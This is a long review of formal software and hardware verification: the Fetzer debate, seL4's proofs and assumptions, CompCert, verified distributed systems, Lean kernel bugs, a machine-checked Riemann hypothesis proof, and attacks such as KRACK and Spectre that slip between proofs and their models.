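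The prediction about "VERIFIED" also failed when the developers of seL4 completed their proof in 2009. The complaints about specifications have held up better. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification for that program would be about as complicated as the program. Somebody also has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step because the requirements aren't formal.

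### The abstract program and the physical machine

*Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) argues that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, was attacking Hoare's 1969 statement that pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical computers to do things. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but people learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty. His objection would apply even if a machine had checked every step of a proof.

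Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other researchers (1989) replied to the journal in *Editorial Process Verification*, calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accusing him of inventing the claim of absolute certainty in order to refute it. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had both made the claim, and compared his ten critics to religious zealots. The editor pointed out that the article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

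Ladkin's *Fetzer* (2019) offers a shorter refutation. If the specification is always true, one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on real hardware. This shows that Fetzer used "impossible" too broadly, but the proof has no practical value because such a specification requires nothing of the program.

The philosopher and logician Jon Barwise gave a better answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He described a "Fallacy of Identification", in which people confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. He thought Fetzer was clear about the difference and that Fetzer's opponents often weren't. But every use of mathematics in engineering has the same gap. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about a model of the bridge, and relies on experience to believe that the model fits. Barwise judged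 that models of computers are better than most, because people design the machines and understand how they work. Three other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had similarly argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters.

Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees what a physical machine will do, but this weakened the case for verification less than either side claimed. Hoare's 1969 paper had already left the reliability of the electronics outside the proof, and the Java midpoint bug shows that the model a proof relies on can be wrong in ways much more ordinary than a faulty transistor. Fetzer's argument does rule out selling a machine as "proved correct" without naming that model.

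In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as mathematically proved, but this was disputed. The design had several layers, from an abstract account of what each instruction should do, through a description of the chip's main blocks, down to the circuit. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the top two layers agreed, and completed part of the proof for the block layer. For the layers below, the designers relied on simulation and other checks.

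Both sides of the Fetzer dispute cited Cohn. Ardis and colleagues listed her VIPER report among the work Fetzer had overlooked. Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, though he was surprised that she was one of three Cambridge researchers who had written in to reject his analysis. She explained in the paper that a proof connects one description with another, and that one can't reason logically about a physical chip or its designers' intentions.

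In 1991 Charter Technologies, which was licensed to market the VIPER microprocessor, sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the proof of the chip's design. Reviewers working for NASA had concluded that engineers had checked the design by extensive simulation and informal argument, as they would for an ordinary chip. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what "proved correct" means.

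### How far to trust a proof checker

HOL belongs to a family of proof assistants that use a design Robin Milner developed about half a century ago. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that in this design "theorem" is a protected data type whose values only the rules of inference can create. One rule takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns "B". These rules make up the kernel. The rest of the program has to call them to create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere can make a proof attempt fail but can't produce a false theorem.

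Lean instead builds a complete record of each proof, called a *proof object*, for its kernel to check. Users can export this record and check it with a different kernel, written by other people in another programming language. Paulson thinks this is largely wasted effort. Proof objects use a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would prefer a simpler logic. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, whereas HOL's users construct such types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where mistakes can't cause contradictions.

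Paulson was writing about an invalid disproof of the *Collatz conjecture* that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026 with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited the Lean kernel bug disclosed that month, and an independent kernel called nanoda also accepted it.

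De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, found that the two kernels had different bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a type's name in another place, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda that lacked its developer's recent fix. A search with an OpenAI system then found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These results answer Paulson's complaint about independent checkers but also support his preference for small kernels, since a simpler kernel would have had fewer mistakes to catch.

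A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False unless set theory is itself contradictory. Gödel's result means that some assumption of this kind will always remain.

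Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which looks circular. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if the proof triggered the bug. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. If a false proof exploited a bug in Lean's runtime, Rust's runtime would be unlikely to have the same bug.

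A kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its readers think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c. This version looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove the false version. But a different mistake, such as adding a condition that no numbers satisfy, would make the statement trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

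Authors can also add axioms. Someone who declares Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom can prove it at once, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof because the theorem follows from the assumption. Readers therefore need Lean's list of the axioms that a proof uses. They also shouldn't rely on what appears on the screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) exploited a bug in Lean's text-handling code, outside the kernel, to make a nonsensical proof appear with blue ticks beside it.

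### Seventeen million lines

In 1945 *Time* magazine wrongly announced that Hans Rademacher had settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. De Millo and colleagues used the episode to show how theorems fail. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it came with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean at ten seconds a line, eight hours every day, would take 16 years.

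The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described. Alpöge therefore hadn't chosen the statement himself, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement fits on one line: for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, except s = 1 and the negative even integers, the real part of s is ½. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

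Volunteers put this statement in a file that used only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. They then exported the proof as plain data, so that malicious code hidden in the source couldn't interfere, and checked it with several kernels. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the data types in the proof. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection.

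People checked this proof together, much as De Millo and colleagues would have wanted, but they read only the one-line statement and had machines check the 17 million lines. They did not get the understanding that a proof usually gives mathematicians. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks and began a guide for human readers with the help of AI. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. A shortened Lean version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the same patient reader could finish it in under four weeks.

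We can reasonably be more confident in this proof than in most proofs that mathematicians have read. The remaining doubts are that set theory might be inconsistent, that several independent checkers might share a fault, or that experts might have misread one line. Fetzer's objection hardly applies, because the theorem is not about a physical object.

Few specifications are this short. Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the theorem's statement. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, called sporadic groups, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought Axiom's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that it was right. A specification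 of an operating system presents the same difficulty, and its readers also have to judge whether it describes the hardware correctly.

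## What have the strongest verified systems delivered?

On 29 July 2009, researchers in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel follows its specification. The kernel's maintainers still celebrate the date in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* because they removed the last "sorry" that day. In the proof assistant Isabelle, "sorry" marks a step assumed without proof.

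seL4 is a *microkernel*, meaning that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines and seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000.

The kernel controls access with *capabilities*. A capability refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and records what its holder may do with that object. A program without a capability for an object can't use it. seL4 has no built-in security policy, unlike the kernels that the PSOS researchers objected to. Its owner sets the policy by deciding which programs get which capabilities.

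### From the specification to the machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, connected three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. The scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, shows how they differ:

- The *abstract specification* describes the result of every request but not how the kernel produces it. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle.
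- The *executable specification* fixes the method. Its scheduler searches a set of queues from the highest priority down, and programs of equal priority take turns. The team generated this version from a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easier than C to translate into logic.
- The C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed, adds pointers, packed bits and other details of memory.

The team proved that the executable specification *refines* the abstract one, meaning that it allows only behavior the abstract one allows. They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also does only what the abstract specification allows.

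Each proof pairs states of two versions of the kernel. For example, a linked list in the C code's memory corresponds to a queue in the executable specification. Whenever the more detailed version takes a step from one of these pairs, the simpler version must be able to take a matching step, and the two resulting states must also form a pair. By induction, the versions stay matched for as long as the kernel runs. The model allows user programs to do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result covers malicious programs.

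Refinement saves a lot of work in later proofs because any Hoare triple that holds for the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code, also holds for the C code. The refinement proof also shows that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never loops forever while handling a request.

Refinement doesn't preserve secrecy so easily. The abstract scheduler may pick any program, so a C scheduler that chose according to one bit of a secret key would still be a correct refinement, and a spy could learn the bit by noticing which program ran. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that the code has precisely the bugs of its specification, but reply that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts.

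The 2009 proof extended only to the C code and assumed that GCC, a compiler of several hundred thousand lines, would translate it correctly. The team later removed this assumption by checking GCC's output. Heiser explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that a tool converts both the C code and the machine code into a common form, and automatic solvers prove the two equivalent one short section at a time. The team built this tool for 32-bit Arm processors. Heiser announced the same result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021).

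### What the proof cost and what it found

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof is 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of C. The 11 person-years work out to between three and four verified lines of C per working day, about the same rate as the group that used Gypsy on the Encrypted Packet Interface. seL4 is also about as fast as the best unverified microkernels, whereas the simplifications the UCLA group made to get a proof had left its kernel about ten times slower.

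Klein and colleagues thought a second kernel of this kind would need only six person-years of proof. They also compared their costs with an industry rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria. By that rule, seL4 would cost $87 million. But Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the work.

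The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them fixed bugs, often a missing check on input from a user program. The rest made the proof easier. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144.

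Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that somebody had forgotten to update. In one, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no device needed attention, but the code checked for zero. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The numbers 16 and 144 are not a comparison of proof with thorough testing, because students using a kernel for their own projects are not trying to break it.

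De Millo and colleagues had warned that changing one line might invalidate a whole proof. The seL4 team found that the effort of re-verifying the kernel depended on the change. One new operation that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, affected under 5 percent of the code but took a person-year to verify. It broke several of the kernel's more than 150 invariants, and the team had to re-prove the altered ones for the whole kernel.

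### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure, as System Z was, so the team proved separate theorems about security. These proofs start from a policy that lists the components of a system and what each may do to the others.

*Authority confinement* means that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it, whatever sequence of requests the components make. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had proved that the question of whether rights can leak is undecidable in general. The seL4 team answered it for one kernel and a restricted class of policies.

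*Integrity* means that a component can change only the data that the policy lets it change. If the policy allows component A only to send messages to component B, A can change only its own data, B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* proves both theorems, and by refinement they hold for the C code.

*Confidentiality* is harder to state because a single run can't show whether a secret has leaked. In microkerneldude's *Closing the gap* (2013), Heiser compares two runs that start out identical except for a secret held by component A. If everything component B can observe is the same in both runs, B can't work out the secret. The team proved that B's observations are the same in every such pair of runs.

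The confidentiality theorem is stronger than the "no read up" rule, which did not stop a Trojan horse from signalling through a file lock. If one component tried to signal another in a similar way through data inside seL4, the receiver would observe different things in the two runs, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not cover signals sent through timing.

The confidentiality proof originally required developers to fix the schedule before building the kernel, so that secrets could not affect when programs ran. Each group of isolated programs got the same time slices for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification project, has since implemented and verified a way to switch between schedules. A system can now use long slices during startup and short ones afterwards.

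The owner still has to choose a sensible policy. If the policy gives every component write access to every other component, the integrity theorem provides no protection.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions about the kernel and its hardware:

- The assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware directly.
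- The hardware works as the model describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it is running within its operating limits.
- The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly. Processors keep copies of recently used data and memory addresses, and the kernel must sometimes clear them. The proof assumes that doing so has no effect on how the kernel itself behaves.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper starting state.
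- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team proved a list of conditions for this, but no machine checked that the list was complete.
- Devices with *direct memory access* behave themselves. A network card, for example, may write to memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. Developers must verify the drivers for such devices.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation acknowledges that this is false, since timing channels are missing.

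The proofs also depend on the logic being consistent and on Isabelle checking them correctly. The Foundation considers the seven assumptions above much more likely to cause trouble.

In March 2026, Heiser wrote that verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions. Four months later, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical crash that affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm, including verified ones. A program could make a page of memory inaccessible and then ask the kernel to clear the cache for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still accessible, so the operation failed inside the kernel and crashed the system. Systems built with the project's two standard toolkits don't give their components the capabilities this attack requires.

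The assumption about caches is true only if the kernel uses the cache operations correctly, and nobody had proved that it did. Klein and colleagues had noted in 2009 that developers could add assertions to the code for conditions like this, which would then need proofs.

The project's best-known statistic comes from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, where the maintainers report no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. The crash doesn't count because they treat the missing check as a failed assumption. A correct proof would also guarantee this result, since a functional correctness defect is a departure from the specification. It is more informative to compare the verified code with the rest of the kernel, where the maintainers have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions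 about compilers and hardware. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), one bug in the unverified support for x86 virtual machines could crash every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. However, much of the unverified code deals with awkward hardware, so we would expect more bugs there anyway.

After the 2026 crash, the maintainers audited the code that is part of verified configurations but not covered by the proofs. In version 17.0.0, they fixed further security problems, several of which Anthropic had reported.

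### Which versions have proofs

A proof of seL4 applies to one version of the kernel on one kind of processor. Andronick warns in *V ⋁ ¬V?* that users who download seL4 do not necessarily have a verified kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the later results for Arm and RISC-V.

| Processor | C code follows specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code follows C code |
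|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

On x86 and ordinary RISC-V, the seL4 proofs do not cover an optimised route for common messages. All the proofs are for a single processor core, although most computers now have several. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

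The real-time extensions let a car's software guarantee processor time to its most urgent tasks. Researchers published the design in 2018, eight years before Proofcraft finished its first proof that the code was correct. This delay suggests that proofs still lag behind products, as Peter Neumann complained in the 1980s.

### Attacking a helicopter

The largest public test of seL4 was in the American military's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired professional penetration testers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the testers gained enough access to its software to be able to crash it or divert it to any location. Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety rather than security.

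The helicopter has one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground and handling the camera. The software on the mission computer was a single large application running on Linux. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of rebuilding it:

1. They moved the whole application into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This didn't make it any more secure, but it made the next step possible.
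2. They split it into separate virtual machines for the ground link and the camera, with a separate component for the network and narrow channels between them.
3. They replaced the virtual machine for the ground link with small programs that run directly on seL4 and handle communication, encryption and mission management. They wrote these in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors.

The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities. The red team then attacked the new system, having been given all its source code and documentation and access to its external communications. The team also had full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already broken in there. It could not get from there to any other part of the mission computer. It could at most send false data to the mission manager, which checks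 what it receives.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked it. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't make the flight unsafe, and the pilot never touched the controls.

This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proof. Between the two attacks, the engineers had also divided up the software, narrowed its connections and rewritten important parts in a safer language. An unverified microkernel might have withstood the same attack. As Roger Schell objected long ago, a team can also fail to break in because it lacks skill or time. If the proof's assumptions hold, it gives a reason to expect that a better team would also fail to get through the kernel. The argument that the whole helicopter was secure remained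 informal, and much of its software had no proof.

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. The kernel also has more users than the A1 systems did. The Chinese manufacturer NIO has used it in mass-produced electric cars since 2024. Heiser admits that building on seL4 is difficult because it comes without drivers, a file system or networking. Most successful projects have involved seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

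### Testing a verified compiler

Compilers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers ran the same tests on verified and unverified ones. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program wrongly. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

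One of these compilers was CompCert. Xavier Leroy, a French computer scientist, had led the effort to prove that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found bugs in every other compiler's optimising stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's, which Leroy's team had verified. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. CompCert performed fewer optimisations than its main rivals, so it had fewer opportunities for error, but that alone would hardly explain a complete absence of such bugs.

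The mistranslations in earlier versions of CompCert came from its front end, which reads the C code and works out the types of its values, and which had no proof. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues found another problem in the stage that produces processor instructions. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The proof didn't rule this out because its model of the processor set no limit on the number, much as the midpoint proof had assumed integers of any size. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the bad instruction.

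## How do verified systems still fail?

Rushby lists three hazards to verification. Developers may build the software to the wrong requirements. They may express the requirements, assumptions or design in logic incorrectly or incompletely, as CompCert's developers did with their model of the processor. The verification tools may also accept something false.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found examples of all three in research prototypes (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each prototype was a distributed system that kept copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service would survive if one crashed. The servers in such a system have to agree on the order of updates even though the network may delay, lose or duplicate their messages. Programmers often get the protocols for this wrong.

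The researchers spent more than eight months on three verified systems. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated and reordered packets, interrupted disk writes and faked operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16:

| System | What the proof is meant to guarantee | Bugs in unproved connecting code | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in tools |
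|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | The servers together behave like one server | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | The servers together behave like one server | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Nobody sees an effect without its cause | 3 | 1 | 0 |

None of the 16 bugs was a protocol bug, although the researchers looked specifically for those. They then sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warned against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users.

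Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with software checked by other techniques using the same resources. That comparison would show whether proof is worth the resources it takes, but Fonseca and colleagues didn't attempt it. Still, eight months of searching without finding a protocol bug is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

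### What the users needed

When a user asks a replicated counter to add one, the counter should go up only once, even if the network delivers the request twice or the user's computer sends it again after getting no answer. IronFleet's code discards repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, and the altered program still passed verification.

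IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew this, that their definition of the guaranteed property didn't include it, and that an application could discard duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues didn't dispute the logic, but they still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to discard duplicates for them.

Rushby leaves wrong requirements out of his assessment of verification. He expects developers to verify mainly small safety monitors, whose requirements come directly from the safety case for the whole system, so an error in them would cast doubt on the system's certification. This reasoning makes sense for a program that only shuts down a reactor, but less so for a database library, whose users may never have written down what they expect.

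One way to find a missing requirement is to build a small application on the specification and see what can be proved about it. When Fonseca and colleagues did this with the counter, they proved that a single request could leave it at any value. Another way is to damage the program deliberately and see whether it still passes verification. Their tool for this disabled random pieces of code and needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to expose the missing requirement, depending on the function.

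### Mistakes in the specification

A specification that contradicts itself would let developers prove any program correct, but Rushby thinks they can eliminate this problem. They can build the specification entirely from definitions that the proof assistant guarantees to be consistent, or show that some example satisfies all its assumptions at once.

A specification that is consistent but wrong is harder to catch. One of Chapar's example programs uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also find the photo. The reader's program was supposed to check for the photo, but it checked for the message it had just found. The check therefore always passed, and would have done so even if the system had lost the photo.

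Mistakes like this are common in specifications that no machine has analysed. Rushby cites a study that mechanically analysed a number of such specifications, some from industry, and found flaws in most. He recommends checking a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it, looking for counterexamples to statements that should not, and running it where possible. Others have found flaws in his own specifications, though none that invalidated his theorems.

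### Bugs next to the proved code

Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in what they call the *shim layer*, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. Some also damaged data:

- Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a user stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read the request and stored a reply. A duplicate of the first packet then arrived and restored "NA", so a third user saw a reply to a request that no longer seemed to exist.
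- Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash at the wrong moment lost the data.
- Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks, and didn't mark the ones that belonged to a user's data. A specially written read request could make the server carry out two commands, after which users got the answers to earlier requests.

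Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network meets the proof's assumptions. But the guarantee doesn't apply to networks that lose packets. The developers also suggested repairs, such as having servers acknowledge each message.

The shim layer, specifications and auxiliary tools where the researchers found the bugs typically came to only a few hundred lines. Testers can concentrate on that code and leave the proved part alone, which makes testing much more manageable. The researchers built tools that test this way, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can also extend the proof to cover more of the system. IronFleet's developers, for example, had proved that every message would fit into a network packet. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no shim bugs.

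### Two correct proofs about Wi-Fi

A 2017 attack on Wi-Fi exploited a gap between two proofs. WPA2, the protocol that protected modern Wi-Fi networks at the time, has two main parts. The first is the *four-way handshake*, in which a device and the network's access point exchange four messages to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh key. The second is the encryption of data with that key.

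In 2005, He, Sundararajan and three colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), nobody had found an attack other than password guessing on the handshake in over a decade.

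The condition about packet numbers is essential. The encryption combines each packet with a stream of random-looking bits computed from the key and the packet number. If two packets, P and Q, have the same key and packet number, they also get the same stream, K. An attacker then sees P ⊕ K and Q ⊕ K, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Combining these with ⊕ cancels K and leaves P ⊕ Q. An attacker who can guess P, which is often a routine message, can then compute Q.

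Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to force this repetition, which they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK:

1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The device installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and replies.
2. An attacker within radio range blocks the reply.
3. The access point assumes that its message was lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets the counter, so its next packets reuse old numbers.

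The attack doesn't invalidate either proof. The attacker never learns the key, so the handshake still does what He and colleagues proved. The encryption proof applies only if packet numbers don't repeat, and the attack makes them repeat. Matthew Green explained in his blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the two parts closely, but apparently nobody had studied them together. The model of the handshake didn't cover when a device should install the key.

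Some software made the attack much worse. A remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it. Android 6 did so, and when the third message arrived again, it installed an all-zero key. The simple fix was to install each key only once, and updated devices can still connect to older equipment.

Green thought nobody had analysed the whole protocol because it was too hard. He also blamed the standards body, which made its documents hard to obtain and hadn't described the handshake's states formally. One reader replied that combining the proofs would have been easy if the standards body had demanded it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK, covering the handshake, the encryption and their interactions. It also gave the first argument in any formalism that the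 repaired protocol meets its security claims. The reader was right that such an analysis was possible, though it came 15 years after the handshake proof.

### Hardware missing from the model

One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from a proved function. When a server had been offline, another server ran this function to list the updates it had missed. The function used more memory for each update, which the proof did not account for. When there were more than 500,000 updates, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server running it.

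The developers of seL4 made a similar omission in their confidentiality proof. They had warned that a processor might contain storage that the kernel never reads and the model therefore leaves out. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that within a month of this warning, a colleague, Anna Lyons, found an example on the processor used for the proof. One Arm instruction loads a value and sets a hidden marker, and another stores a value only if the marker is still set. The kernel didn't clear the marker when it switched programs, so one program could send a bit to the next by setting the marker or leaving it alone, and the next could read the bit by testing the marker.

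The team responded with more proof, using a detailed model of the Arm instruction set to search systematically for other state that the kernel needed to clear. Other researchers had tested the model against real processors.

Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits things that most machine models leave out altogether. It can affect a line as ordinary as this:

`if (i < length) r = a[i]`

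In the usual model, the program reads the list `a` only if position `i` is inside it. But many processors predict the outcome of that check, run ahead, and discard the result if the prediction was wrong. The data they fetched stays in the cache. If the program then uses `r`, the value read from `a`, as a position in a second list, the part of that list now in the cache depends on `r`. An attacker who supplies an `i` beyond the end of `a` can work out the value stored there by timing later reads.

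A proof that a program never reads outside a list is correct for its model of the computer. That model contains registers and main memory, but no cache, clock or guesses by the processor about what to run next, so it can't represent a leak that depends on them. *Rowhammer* attacks get around memory proofs in a similar way. They read some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change, whereas in the model a cell changes only when a program writes to it.

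Researchers have modeled some timing effects without predicting actual times. For cryptographic code, a model can record every branch a program takes and every memory address it uses. If the record is the same for every secret key, an attacker who measures these effects learns nothing about the key. After Spectre, several groups extended such models to cover the instructions a processor runs on a wrong guess.

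For seL4, Heiser and colleagues designed *time protection*. The kernel gives isolated programs separate parts of the shared cache, clears whatever it can't divide before switching between them, and makes each switch take a fixed time. This needs processors that let software clear all the relevant state, and many don't. Murray and van Oorschot note that a model that includes speculative execution may still leave out some other exotic processor feature.

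### Tools that wrongly report success

IronFleet's tools could approve any program, including one that asserted something false. Its developers had packaged the automatic solver with libraries for the wrong type of processor, so the solver crashed whenever it started. The program that managed the verification read a summary that listed no errors and stopped reading before the next message, which reported the crash. It then built the software as usual. Fonseca and colleagues also found that the verifier reported that the files had passed if a user interrupted verification from the keyboard.

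Both bugs were outside the part of the tools that does the reasoning, so a more trustworthy proof kernel wouldn't have prevented them. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that tools treat any unexpected event as a failure. They also recommend testing before each release that the tools reject an incorrect program.

### Mathematical problems that turn out to be easier

Proofs about cryptographic protocols usually assume that some mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, cannot be solved in a reasonable time. They show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve that problem. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because many people have tried and failed to solve them, but nobody has proved that they are.

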